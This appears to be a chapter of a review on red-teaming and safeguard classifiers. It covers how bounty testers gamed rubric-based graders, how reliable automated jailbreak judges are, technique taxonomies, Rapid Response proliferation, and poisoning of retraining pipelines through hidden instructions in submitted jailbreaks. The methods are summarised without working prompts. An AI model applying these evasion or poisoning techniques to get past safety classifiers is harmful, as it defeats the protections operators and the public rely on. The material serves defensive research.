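In 2022, Anthropic relied on its crowdworkers to recognise a correct answer. It now judges answers against a rubric drawn from five answers by the unfiltered model, so an error that appears in most of the five goes into the rubric as if it were right.

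HackerOne staff used Claude to grade the submitted answers. They and the researchers set aside 28 of the 113 reports, mostly because those reports did not apply or covered the wrong subject. Testers learned which of their answers had passed, but not the scores, and could resubmit once. They also had to send message IDs so that, if at least two answers in a report passed, Anthropic could look up the original exchanges and grade them again. This made it hard to submit an invented answer.

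### Three answers about bread

Suppose the school makes a rubric of twelve items for its bread question. Unfiltered answers cover eight of them on average, so the pass mark is four. Here are three invented answers, already decoded:

| Rubric item | Short recipe | Fragment | Long essay on baking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of flour | Yes | | Yes |
| Ratio of water to flour | Yes | | |
| Amount of yeast | Yes | | |
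| Amount of salt | | | |
| Kneading time | Yes | | Yes |
| Length of first rise | Yes | | Yes |
| Shaping the loaf | | | |
| Second rise | | Yes | |
| Oven temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steam in the oven | | | Yes |
| Baking time | Yes | Yes | |
| Test that the loaf is done | | | |
| **Score** | **7** | **3** | **5** |
| **Result** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

The short recipe rightly passes, since a pupil could bake an edible loaf from it. The fragment fails because it covers only the last steps. The essay passes because each detail matches a rubric item, but it should fail because nobody could bake bread from it. It rambles through pizza, brioche and scones, gives a kneading time for one and an oven temperature for another, and omits the amounts of water and yeast.

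The pass mark is also lower than "half" suggests. Half of what an unfiltered answer covers is only a third of the rubric.

### How testers exploited the grading

The most successful reports in 2024 relied mainly on answers like that essay. Testers replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vaguer or more innocent ones, and got an answer on a related subject that shared much of the technical vocabulary. They also asked for very long answers, which gained points through length alone. For one question, Sharma and colleagues judged two submissions that scored 5 and 8 out of 12 less useful to someone planning harm than an unfiltered answer that scored 10.

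The grader's instructions made this easier by telling it to count a phrase even where the answer seemed to bury it in irrelevant text. That is a sensible precaution against hidden answers, but it also gives full points to text that makes little sense. In later automated tests, Anthropic added a final step that the bounty had lacked, in which a language model decided whether the answer had really dealt with the question. The researchers found that this reduced false successes.

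The researchers also replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts on other versions of the model. Even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time. They think the rate was low because testers had changed what the questions meant, although some of the prompts were probably just experiments.

Loose grading made the filter look weaker than it was. Nine reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions when the grader required half the detail of an unfiltered answer, but none contained more than five when the researchers required full detail. Loose grading also made the bounty a poorer test of the filter. Testers had found that the grader was easier to beat than the filter, and because half the detail was enough to get paid, they had little reason to look for a jailbreak that produced complete answers.

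According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions for later rounds and showed testers the earlier questions with their rubrics, so that they could see what a useful answer contained. It also raised the reward by 5% for each answer that reached 75% of the unfiltered level of detail. On the bread rubric that means six items, so the short recipe would earn the extra money but the essay would not.

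Cunningham and colleagues say that the samples improved the quality of submissions, but they do not report how many testers still exploited the grading. The ordinary pass mark stayed at half. A higher mark for the bonus makes padding harder but still possible. A tester who studies a rubric learns how to collect points as well as how to write a good report.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

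Many published attack success rates come from simpler judges, which read an answer and decide whether it is harmful. The choice of judge can greatly change the result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65%. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would report about 117 successes, while the least sensitive chat model would report six or seven.

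Conversations with several messages cause similar disagreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a judge based on a GPT model seldom flagged harmless answers but often disagreed with people about harmful ones. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from attacked models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges often did little better than guessing. When the request was direct, one judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. These were hard cases, because the researchers had labelled only answers that a different judge had already marked as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The results are therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on all attempts,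 but they do give good reason to doubt a reported success that no person has checked.

False successes matter most for attacks that make many tries. Some automated methods try up to 10,000 variants of one question and count a success if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would flag about ten of 10,000 answers even if none were harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved a method that makes many tries from first place to last. Asking several judges to vote is less reliable, because for some requests all the judges agreed and were wrong.

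Attacks on AI agents are easier to judge because a judge can check whether the agent did something observable, as the program in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), an automatic judge's verdicts on whether attacks on web agents had succeeded matched human verdicts in 91% of 1,584 runs. Two judges in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reached 94% and 98% agreement on samples with equal numbers of reported successes and failures, but every error the auditors found was a failed attack that the judge had counted as a success.

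### Judges trained on tournament data

An organiser can also train a judge on earlier rounds of its own contest. In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, automated attackers tried to get coding assistants to write malicious code or explain how to carry out cyberattacks. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from NOVA University of Lisbon built judges for its attack system using labelled conversations from two tournaments and seven practice rounds. People supplied some of the labels, and software that inspects code without running it supplied others.

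The table compares three of the team's judges for malicious code.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, instructions only | 62.5% | 98.8% | 63.9% |
| CodeBERT, a small model trained on the labels | 75.0% | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, trained on the labels | 88.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% |

The large untrained model had high recall, but its overall accuracy was less impressive. Nearly 60% of the labelled code was malicious, so a judge that labelled everything malicious would have been right almost as often. A model about a ninth of its size classified the code considerably better after training on roughly 1,300 examples.

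Horal and colleagues chose the judge with the highest precision because their system used its verdicts to plan further attacks, and a false success would have misdirected them. Precision also matters for a bounty that pays for each success, since false successes would be paid for too. A company checking whether its filter can be bypassed should worry more about recall, since every success the judge misses makes the filter look safer than it is.

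The method needs enough examples of both kinds. Only 181 of about 1,600 labelled explanations were malicious, which was too few to train a judge, so the team used the large untrained model. That model missed a third of the malicious explanations in testing. For code, the test set had only about 145 examples, which the team drew at random from the same rounds as the training data. Near-copies of one attack may have ended up in both sets, in which case the judge would do worse on a new technique.

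### Labels for technique

A success label doesn't record how an attempt worked. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, tested whether labels for technique would help a model recognise attacks. At Sapienza University of Rome, 48 master's students each spent a two-hour session attacking Minerva, a small Italian language model. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand, often with several techniques each, using a taxonomy of seven families:

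| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or puts the request in a story | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters or applies pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
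| Data poisoning | Prepares the ground with false premises or earlier messages | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority | 100 | 11.0% |

Direct requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. Requests in disguised text succeeded only slightly more often, perhaps because a small model often cannot decode them. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same problem with encoded requests in the 2023 experiment. The ranking of techniques could be quite different on a stronger model.

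Giarrusso and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful attacks and asked whether each user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy in its instructions and 78% with it. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed two it had previously recognised, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Still, all 91 conversations were attacks. A model that had simply become more suspicious would also have improved, and checking for this would require measuring the false-positive rate on harmless conversations. GPT-5 still identified only 26% of the technique families with the taxonomy, compared with 22% without it, so better recognition of particular tactics may explain little of the gain.

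The researchers acknowledge that the data set was too small to train a dedicated detector. A provider with more data could use technique labels for a simpler purpose, to find which kinds of attack are scarce in a training set. Half of the students' conversations involved role play or fiction and only a tenth involved disguised text, so a classifier trained on all of them would have far more examples of role play or fiction to learn from.

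### What a successful bypass is worth

An answer can get past the filter and pass the rubric but still be worse than the one an honest user would get. Earlier evidence suggested that disguising a request made the answers much worse. In Cunningham and colleagues' science test of Claude Opus 4, the more damaging of two jailbreaks cut accuracy to 32.3%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

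Zhu, Wang and colleagues came to a very different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks, many from Anthropic's bounty and others from expert red-teamers and published research, on harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible.

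Both studies used the same science test, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Model | Jailbreaks | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when jailbroken | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | One | 74.2% | 32.3% | 56% |
| Opus 4 | Another | 74.2% | 49.0% | 34% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Average of 28 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Average of 28 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.6 | Average of 28 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
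| Opus 4.6, longest reasoning | Average of 28 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Part of the difference is that stronger models can decode disguises that defeat weaker ones. But Sonnet 4.5 lost much less than Opus 4 did, even though the two normally score the same. The choice of jailbreaks probably explains much of that gap. Cunningham and colleagues used two elaborate jailbreaks, while the average of 28 includes some that barely change the question. Zhu and colleagues found that losses rose with the amount of text a jailbreak added. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best, as a determined attacker might, which raised the scores further.

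The loss in performance also depends on the kind of task. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 7.7% across five benchmarks, but it lost about 25% on the one that involves planning laboratory work in many steps, and between 0% and 6% on the other four. Jailbreaking impaired reasoning more than factual recall, and someone trying to carry out a complicated process needs both.

Attackers can also evade a filter without losing much accuracy, which is a more serious finding for a company that relies on its filter. Zhu and colleagues put 25 harmful biology requests through Anthropic's deployed classifier. Some complicated disguises got past it more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. An automated attack, which searches for text that lowers the classifier's score, got past it 92–100% of the time on three models and reduced their ability by less than 5%. Versions that evaded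 the classifier better did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. This weakens the earlier argument for a filter that only forces attackers into clumsier disguises, although that argument may still hold for people without the skill or money to run such a search.

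These numbers cover only Anthropic models and harmless stand-in questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer beat the company's current classifiers. In a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent on longer biology tasks, nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average. The agent also kept reverting to plain text, which a monitor could have read. An attacker who adapted a jailbreak to such tasks might see a smaller drop.

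## Turning a few attempts into a training set

A new jailbreak may turn up only a handful of times before the operator has to respond to it. A classifier usually needs thousands of examples to learn something new, and copying the same five attempts many times risks teaching it to recognise only those five texts. Developers therefore use proliferation, which means having a language model write many variants of one observed jailbreak. (They can also have a model write training data from a list of rules, with no observed attempt to start from.)

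Suppose the school has collected 40 successful attempts to get its chatbot to discuss forbidden subjects, such as bread and paper aeroplanes. Its staff could turn them into training data as follows:

1. **Remove duplicates.** Near-copies go as well as exact ones, which leaves 15 attempts by six pupils.
2. **Group the attempts by strategy.** Some pupils told the chatbot a story, some used a code, and some split their request across several messages.
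3. **Write variants.** A language model reads one attempt, summarises its strategy and applies it to other forbidden subjects.
4. **Add harmless look-alikes.** These might be coded questions about bus times or stories set in a bakery.
5. **Set aside test data.** Staff keep all the split requests out of training, along with everything by one of the pupils. Each variant stays on the same side as the attempt it came from.
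6. **Fine-tune the classifier.** This means training the existing classifier further on the new examples.
7. **Reset the threshold.** If the old filter blocked 3 of 1,000 harmless conversations, staff choose the threshold at which the new one also blocks 3.

Without the last step, staff could mistake a stricter classifier for a better one.

### The Rapid Response study

The method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They argued that developers who cannot build a filter that stops every jailbreak should learn to block each new kind quickly. To test this, they attacked three chat models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Meta's Llama Guard 2 acted as the input classifier. The attacks used six strategies:

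- having one model revise a request until another model answers it
- placing the request inside a different task
- persuading the model to adopt new rules
- filling the prompt with invented examples of harmful answers
- approaching the forbidden subject gradually over several messages
- encoding the request

For each strategy, the researchers made a training set, a test set, and a second test set with an altered version of the strategy. The alterations included adding misspellings and moving the request into a different kind of task. No harmful request appeared in more than one set. A model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, and five defences used them in different ways:

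| Defence | How it used the examples and variants | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model wrote a search pattern for each one, and the filter blocked any message that matched a pattern | Very well on the same strategies, much worse on altered versions |
| Fine-tuned guard | The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on them | Best on both |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learned from numerical summaries of each text | Much worse on altered versions |
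| Examples in the guard's prompt | Llama Guard 2 saw the five most similar ones before judging a message | Lost less on altered versions than text patterns did |
| Defensive suffix | The system added a reminder of the model's principles to the user's message | Sometimes better on altered versions, but gained little from more variants |

After the researchers had observed one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. About one in sixteen of the altered attacks that would previously have worked still did.

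With one example per strategy, text patterns also cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 15. A pattern matches particular strings of characters, which works because attacks that follow one strategy tend to share wording. An altered strategy can keep the idea but drop that wording, and the pattern then fails to match. The guard is a language model, so it can detect similarities that remain when the wording changes.

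The fine-tuned guard blocked only slightly more harmless WildChat queries than before, which suggests it had become better at telling attacks from harmless messages, rather than just stricter. But its harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues say this probably explains part of the result. They also reset the threshold using the training data, where a classifier tends to look better than it is. An operator would do better to use harmless conversations the classifier has never seen.

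### More variants or a better writer

The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Averaged over both test sets, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks when trained with no variants and about 1.3% when trained with 1,000 per strategy. The researchers repeated the original examples to make the training sets equally large, so the gain came from the variety of the examples, not the amount of text.

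The writing models ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40% for one defence, but the other four defences gained little.

Even so, a model that writes variants poorly can produce mislabelled data. In one variant, the model was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked how to make a device to warn a community of an emergency. The training set would label that text harmful, like the earlier question about yeast. Such mistakes are harder for a person to notice among a thousand variants, so developers need to check the variants as well as the original attempts.

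### Learning a code or the act of encoding

For the encoding strategy, Peng and colleagues trained the guard on two encodings and tested it on a third. The guard could pass this test by decoding the message and judging the request inside, or by treating every encoded message as an attack. The test cannot show which happened, because all its encoded messages were harmful and its harmless queries came from ordinary conversations.

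The second explanation seems more likely because some encoded variants were muddled. For example, one decoded to a question about ensuring secure access to a network, when the model should have written one about breaking into a network. If a nearly innocent request is labelled "harmful", the encoding itself is the clearest clue left to learn from.

Research on code-breaking also suggests that two encodings are too few to teach a general skill. *ALICE* (2025) describes a model trained to solve ciphers in which each letter stands for another. When the total amount of training was held constant, the model solved unfamiliar ciphers reliably only after training on between 1,000 and 1,500 different ones. The comparison is loose, since a guard built on a language model may already be able to decode some common encodings.

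Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how to separate the two explanations. They disguised harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects in the same way, by replacing letters with look-alike symbols. They measured refusals by four small chat models rather than by separate filters, but the same test would work on a classifier.

| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused | Disguised harmless requests refused |
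|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmful and harmless disguised requests equally often. A test with only harmful requests would not show this and would rank Llama as the safest of the four on disguised text. With a second disguise, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so a result for one encoding may not hold for another.

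Attacks of this kind usually include instructions that tell the model about the encoding, and the researchers also tested those instructions with the request left in plain letters. For two of the four models, the instructions explained the loss of discrimination better than the altered characters did.

Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all encoded text. A school might reasonably choose a model that does, but a programming assistant that did so would annoy its users, because programmers handle encoded text every day. An operator who wants the filter to block only harmful requests needs harmless text in the same encoding for both training and testing.

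### Why a random split is misleading

If an operator divides the data at random, variants of one attempt can end up in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the classifier's test scores. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) avoid this by assigning every paraphrase and disguised copy of a text to the same set as the original. They also remove near-duplicates of training texts from some of their test sets.

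Texts from one source can resemble each other even when none is a copy. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. On a random split, one classifier scored 0.996 at ranking attacks above harmless texts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Fomin held out each collection in turn, the score fell to 0.912. Many collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could label a text correctly by recognising its source. But accuracy also fell on collections that contained both.

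The same objection applies to the Rapid Response study. Language models wrote the variants in its training set, while the harmless queries came from people. The guard may have learned partly to distinguish machine-written text from human messages, which would help less against human attackers.

Splitting the data by author deals with a related problem, which is that a model may learn the habits of individual writers rather than the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined language-understanding datasets in which a few prolific writers had produced many of the examples, and found that models did worse on examples by writers absent from the training data. The risk is at least as great with jailbreaks, since a few prolific attackers often supply most of the attempts.

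Holding out a prolific attacker's attempts or a whole strategy removes some of the best training examples. To avoid this loss, the operator can hold out each attacker or strategy in turn, average the results, and then train the released filter on all the attempts. The average estimates how well the training method works against unfamiliar attacks, but the operator needs new attempts to measure the released filter itself.

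### Look-alikes from the wrong place

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained to resist prompt attacks learn to rely on cues such as trigger words, and then reject harmless text that contains them. Developers of WildJailbreak and several other training sets added harmless examples to prevent this.

Shire and Kim tested that remedy's limits on prompt-injection detectors. Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1 in the ordinary test but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts on security and AI that they had selected from public collections. After they added look-alikes to the training data, the detectors flagged almost none of the test prompts that people had written to resemble attacks. But many of the false alarms on the public prompts remained, and adding more look-alikes didn't solve the problem.

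Moving the threshold could not fix this either. In one run, the detector gave about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging fewer than 10% of the prompts from public collections. The researchers chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to how the detector would perform on ordinary traffic.

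Shire and Kim did not test whether look-alikes from the same public sources would have worked better. A provider could try this with its own logs, which contain real conversations that its filter blocked by mistake. Those conversations are probably better look-alikes than examples invented by a model.

### Noticing that a jailbreak has worked

Rapid Response depends on first finding successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if it could not do so beforehand. This is plausible for checks that are too slow or expensive to run during a conversation, such as human review. But their experiment treated an automatic judge's verdicts as correct, and such judges miss some successful jailbreaks and count some failed ones as successes.

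The approach also lets some attacks succeed before the filter changes. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers. It is a poor defence if one answer could cause a catastrophe.

Later researchers have tried to find new jailbreaks automatically. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own classifications, without new human labels, cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

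This worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually. If a detector marked a completely new kind as harmless, it would train on its own mistake. To catch such cases, Piet and colleagues replaced the question in a suspicious prompt with known harmful questions and checked whether a model answered them. This method was less accurate than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks and flagging 1% of harmless queries. But it found some new automated attacks that the detector had missed, so it could help choose which prompts human reviewers should read.

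In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead looked for prompts unlike anything in the training data. Their small classifier adapted to new attacks in a median of two updates, compared with four for a version of Llama Guard. After all the updates, its median F1 score on familiar prompts was 85%, five points above the best alternative, so it had kept most of its earlier ability.

A search for unusual text misses harmful text that looks ordinary. When Ming, Chen and colleagues later tried AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation, it never flagged either, because the wording was ordinary.

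### A filter retrained from live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Sangfor's security staff confirm that something is getting past the filter and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then produce about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples.

For a new disguise, a model works out the rewriting rules from the examples, then applies them to harmful and harmless requests with known labels. Unlike in Rapid Response, the classifier therefore also trains on harmless text in the new disguise. Another model checks each sample's label and whether the batch covers all ten of Sangfor's harm categories.

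The deployed filter helps choose the final training set. The system keeps every sample that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. In two cases, the old filter had failed in opposite directions:

| New threat | Harmful text caught, before | Harmful text caught, after | Harmless text blocked, before | Harmless text blocked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
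| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The old filter already caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but it did so by blocking two-thirds of the harmless role play too.

Each round starts from the base model and uses the samples kept from every earlier round. This takes more computation than updating the latest filter, but it helps the classifier retain what it learned, and staff can discard a bad round without it affecting the next one. The system releases a new version only if it does well on the new threat and has not lost more than five F1 points on any earlier one.

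A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's previous process. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the samples are weak in such languages. Proliferation may therefore help least where a filter also had the least original training data. The system also handles only single messages and single exchanges, so it would miss requests split across a conversation.

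These results come from the company's own product, and most of the test examples came from the same traffic as the threats. But the filter also improved on three sets of attacks that the researchers reproduced from published methods and kept out of training. On one of those sets, its F1 score rose from 71 in the original version to 92 in the latest.

### Poisoned submissions

A company that trains on submitted jailbreaks lets attackers write part of its training data. An attacker can exploit this by submitting text designed to make the retrained filter fail in a particular way, which is called poisoning.

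Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested a poisoning attack on the Rapid Response method, which they say Anthropic has adopted. The attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not change the harmless examples or the labels. Each submission was a working jailbreak, so it passed the defender's check, but it also carried hidden instructions for the model that writes variants of submitted jailbreaks. That model then produced text of the attacker's choosing, which was labelled harmful in the training set. This is an indirect prompt injection aimed at the training process. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison about 1% of a 6,000-sample training set.

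An attacker can use poisoning to make the filter block innocent text. Huang and colleagues targeted particular formats, school and university subjects, and product names. In some formats the filter blocked every harmless question. When they targeted professional law, it blocked 98% of harmless legal questions. Across the five subjects they targeted, it blocked an average of 78%, compared with about 5% in other subjects. A company could use this to make a chatbot refuse questions about a competitor. Widespread false alarms could also force the operator to raise the threshold, which would let more real jailbreaks through.

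An attacker can also use poisoning to leave a gap in the filter. After poisoning, up to 96% of harmful requests got past the filter if they included a phrase or theme the attacker had chosen. The gap also covered kinds of jailbreak the filter had just trained on.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model inspected submissions for hidden instructions. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions overall and up to 24.1% of some types, and it rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second defence, removing the hidden instructions, often deleted the whole submission or left traces of the instructions behind, so discarding a suspicious submission seems safer than repairing it.

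The second defence was to write the variants with SecAlign, Meta's injection-resistant model. It did not follow the hidden instructions, and the share of harmless legal questions blocked fell from 98% to zero. But the attacks used fixed templates, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapted to SecAlign to do better. Many of the replayed attacks from Microsoft's contest had already succeeded against it. Using a resistant model also doesn't help if poisoned text enters the training set directly, and in further tests such text was enough to create a gap.

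General data-cleaning tools are unlikely to catch poisoned text, which can be well written. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), filters that select good-quality text for training language models kept poisoned and clean versions of three published datasets at rates that differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

Checking the variants themselves should help more. Much of the poison is harmless text labeled harmful, and a check like Sangfor's, which verifies that each sample fits its label, might remove it. Ming and colleagues did not test this against poisoning, but they decided to keep human confirmation at the start of each round, partly because it makes the process harder to poison. A person who confirms that a jailbreak works could still miss instructions hidden inside it.

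An operator can also limit the damage by capping how many training samples come from one contributor and recording which submission produced each variant. These measures don't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can open several accounts. But the records would let staff remove a bad contributor's samples and retrain.

Before release, the operator should measure false positives separately for different subjects, formats and names. Suppose one harmless conversation in 10,000 mentions a certain company, and poisoning makes the filter block all of them. An overall false-positive rate of 0.10% would rise to 0.11%, which would be easy to miss. A test of harmless questions about that company would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to include it. Gaps in what the filter blocks are harder to find this way, because the operator would have to guess the phrase or theme that the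 attacker chose.

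## Building the classifier: Anthropic's programme from 2024 to 2026

Rapid Response and Sangfor's system both build their training data from attacks that have got past a filter. Anthropic's main classifiers start instead from written rules about what the chatbot may and may not discuss. The company has rebuilt these classifiers several times since 2024, repeatedly using what it learned from people's attacks to decide what to change.

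Developers had long trained chatbots to refuse the attacks that testers found. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues saw that this training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore turned to separate classifiers, which they could retrain on machine-written examples without waiting for people to supply new attacks.

### From written rules to training examples

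Anthropic calls the rules a constitution. The one that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons and consists of two lists. The harmful list includes subjects such as acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless list is much longer and includes household cleaning products, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory work. It also includes crimes such as making a fake identity card and hacking into a government database, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons and has to learn to ignore other crimes.

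For the school that bans bread recipes, the harmful list might contain mixing dough and baking loaves. The harmless list might contain the history of bread, how yeast works and how to make jam. Anthropic's researchers turn such lists into training data in stages:

1. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover every category on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
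3. The researchers transform the requests and answers. They translate them, reword them, change the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes.
4. They add a fixed pool of harmless text from outside contractors, rather than from customers' conversations.

A transformed example keeps its label, since its meaning should not have changed, so the classifier is trained on the same forbidden request in many forms. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of transformation, more training data and a larger classifier each generally improved detection at a fixed rate of false alarms.

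Data from the harmless list improved security as well as users' convenience. It made the classifiers more than 40% more robust, even though the training set already contained the contractors' harmless text. This is probably because a classifier that cannot tell a school chemistry question from a dangerous one needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, which lets more attacks through. Dropping any of the list's three parts (harmless chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and other harmless subjects) made the classifiers worse. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by adding a category for whatever the previous version had wrongly blocked.

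The researchers also had a language model invent attacks. Working from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, it outlined a whole conversation and then wrote each part. Attacks that worked became examples for later attempts. To balance the attacks, the researchers used a separate process to generate about as many harmless questions on the same dangerous subjects. When they used this material, it generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. They left it out of their published chemical-weapons classifiers altogether, because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they confused the training.

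### A rule against codes

Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a code with the chatbot, and any request for an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the question. It is meant to block these messages even if their content is harmless.

The Rapid Response study left unclear whether the guard had learned to interpret encoded requests or simply to flag them as suspicious. Here the system deliberately blocks codes at the start, because the output classifier receives only the answer and can judge it only if it makes sense by itself. This also blocks people who want to invent a cipher for a puzzle or a language for a novel.

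### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier scores an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. To make this possible, the researchers gave a language model a small extra component that turns the model's internal state after each token into a score.

Suppose an answer has *T* tokens. Its label *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After token *t*, the classifier gives a probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. Training adjusts the classifier to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

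$$\text{loss} = \lambda \, L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. It equals −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, the penalty is 0.11 if *p*ₜ is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The formula adds up the penalties for all the tokens, so the total is lower if the classifier recognises a harmful answer early. *L*_text measures how well the model still predicts the next token, as in ordinary language-model training. This term discourages the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets its weight.

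There are two ways to define *p*ₜ. It can be the score after the latest token or the highest score so far. If the scores are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest so far are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. The second definition is closer to how the filter works in use, since a low score later on cannot restart an answer that the filter has already stopped. But it makes training less stable, because only the token with the highest score gets corrected. Sharma and colleagues began with the first definition and moved gradually to the second:

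$$p_t = (1-\omega)\, s_t + \omega \max_{k \le t} s_k$$

Here *s*ₜ is the score after token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Both classifiers were more accurate when they gave their verdict as an ordinary predicted word. The input classifier works that way, but the researchers accepted some loss of accuracy in the output classifier so that it could score every token. Both classifiers also did better when built from a model with no safety training. Safety training can teach a model a different standard of harm from the constitution's, such as treating every mention of explosives as forbidden.

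To check whether the output classifier stopped harmful answers soon enough, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off each flagged answer at the point where the user would have stopped seeing text. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts, the visible part was already harmful.

### The private bounty of 2024

In 2024, Anthropic ran a bounty to test a prototype before it had a version that customers could use. Of 800 applicants, it invited 405, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built.

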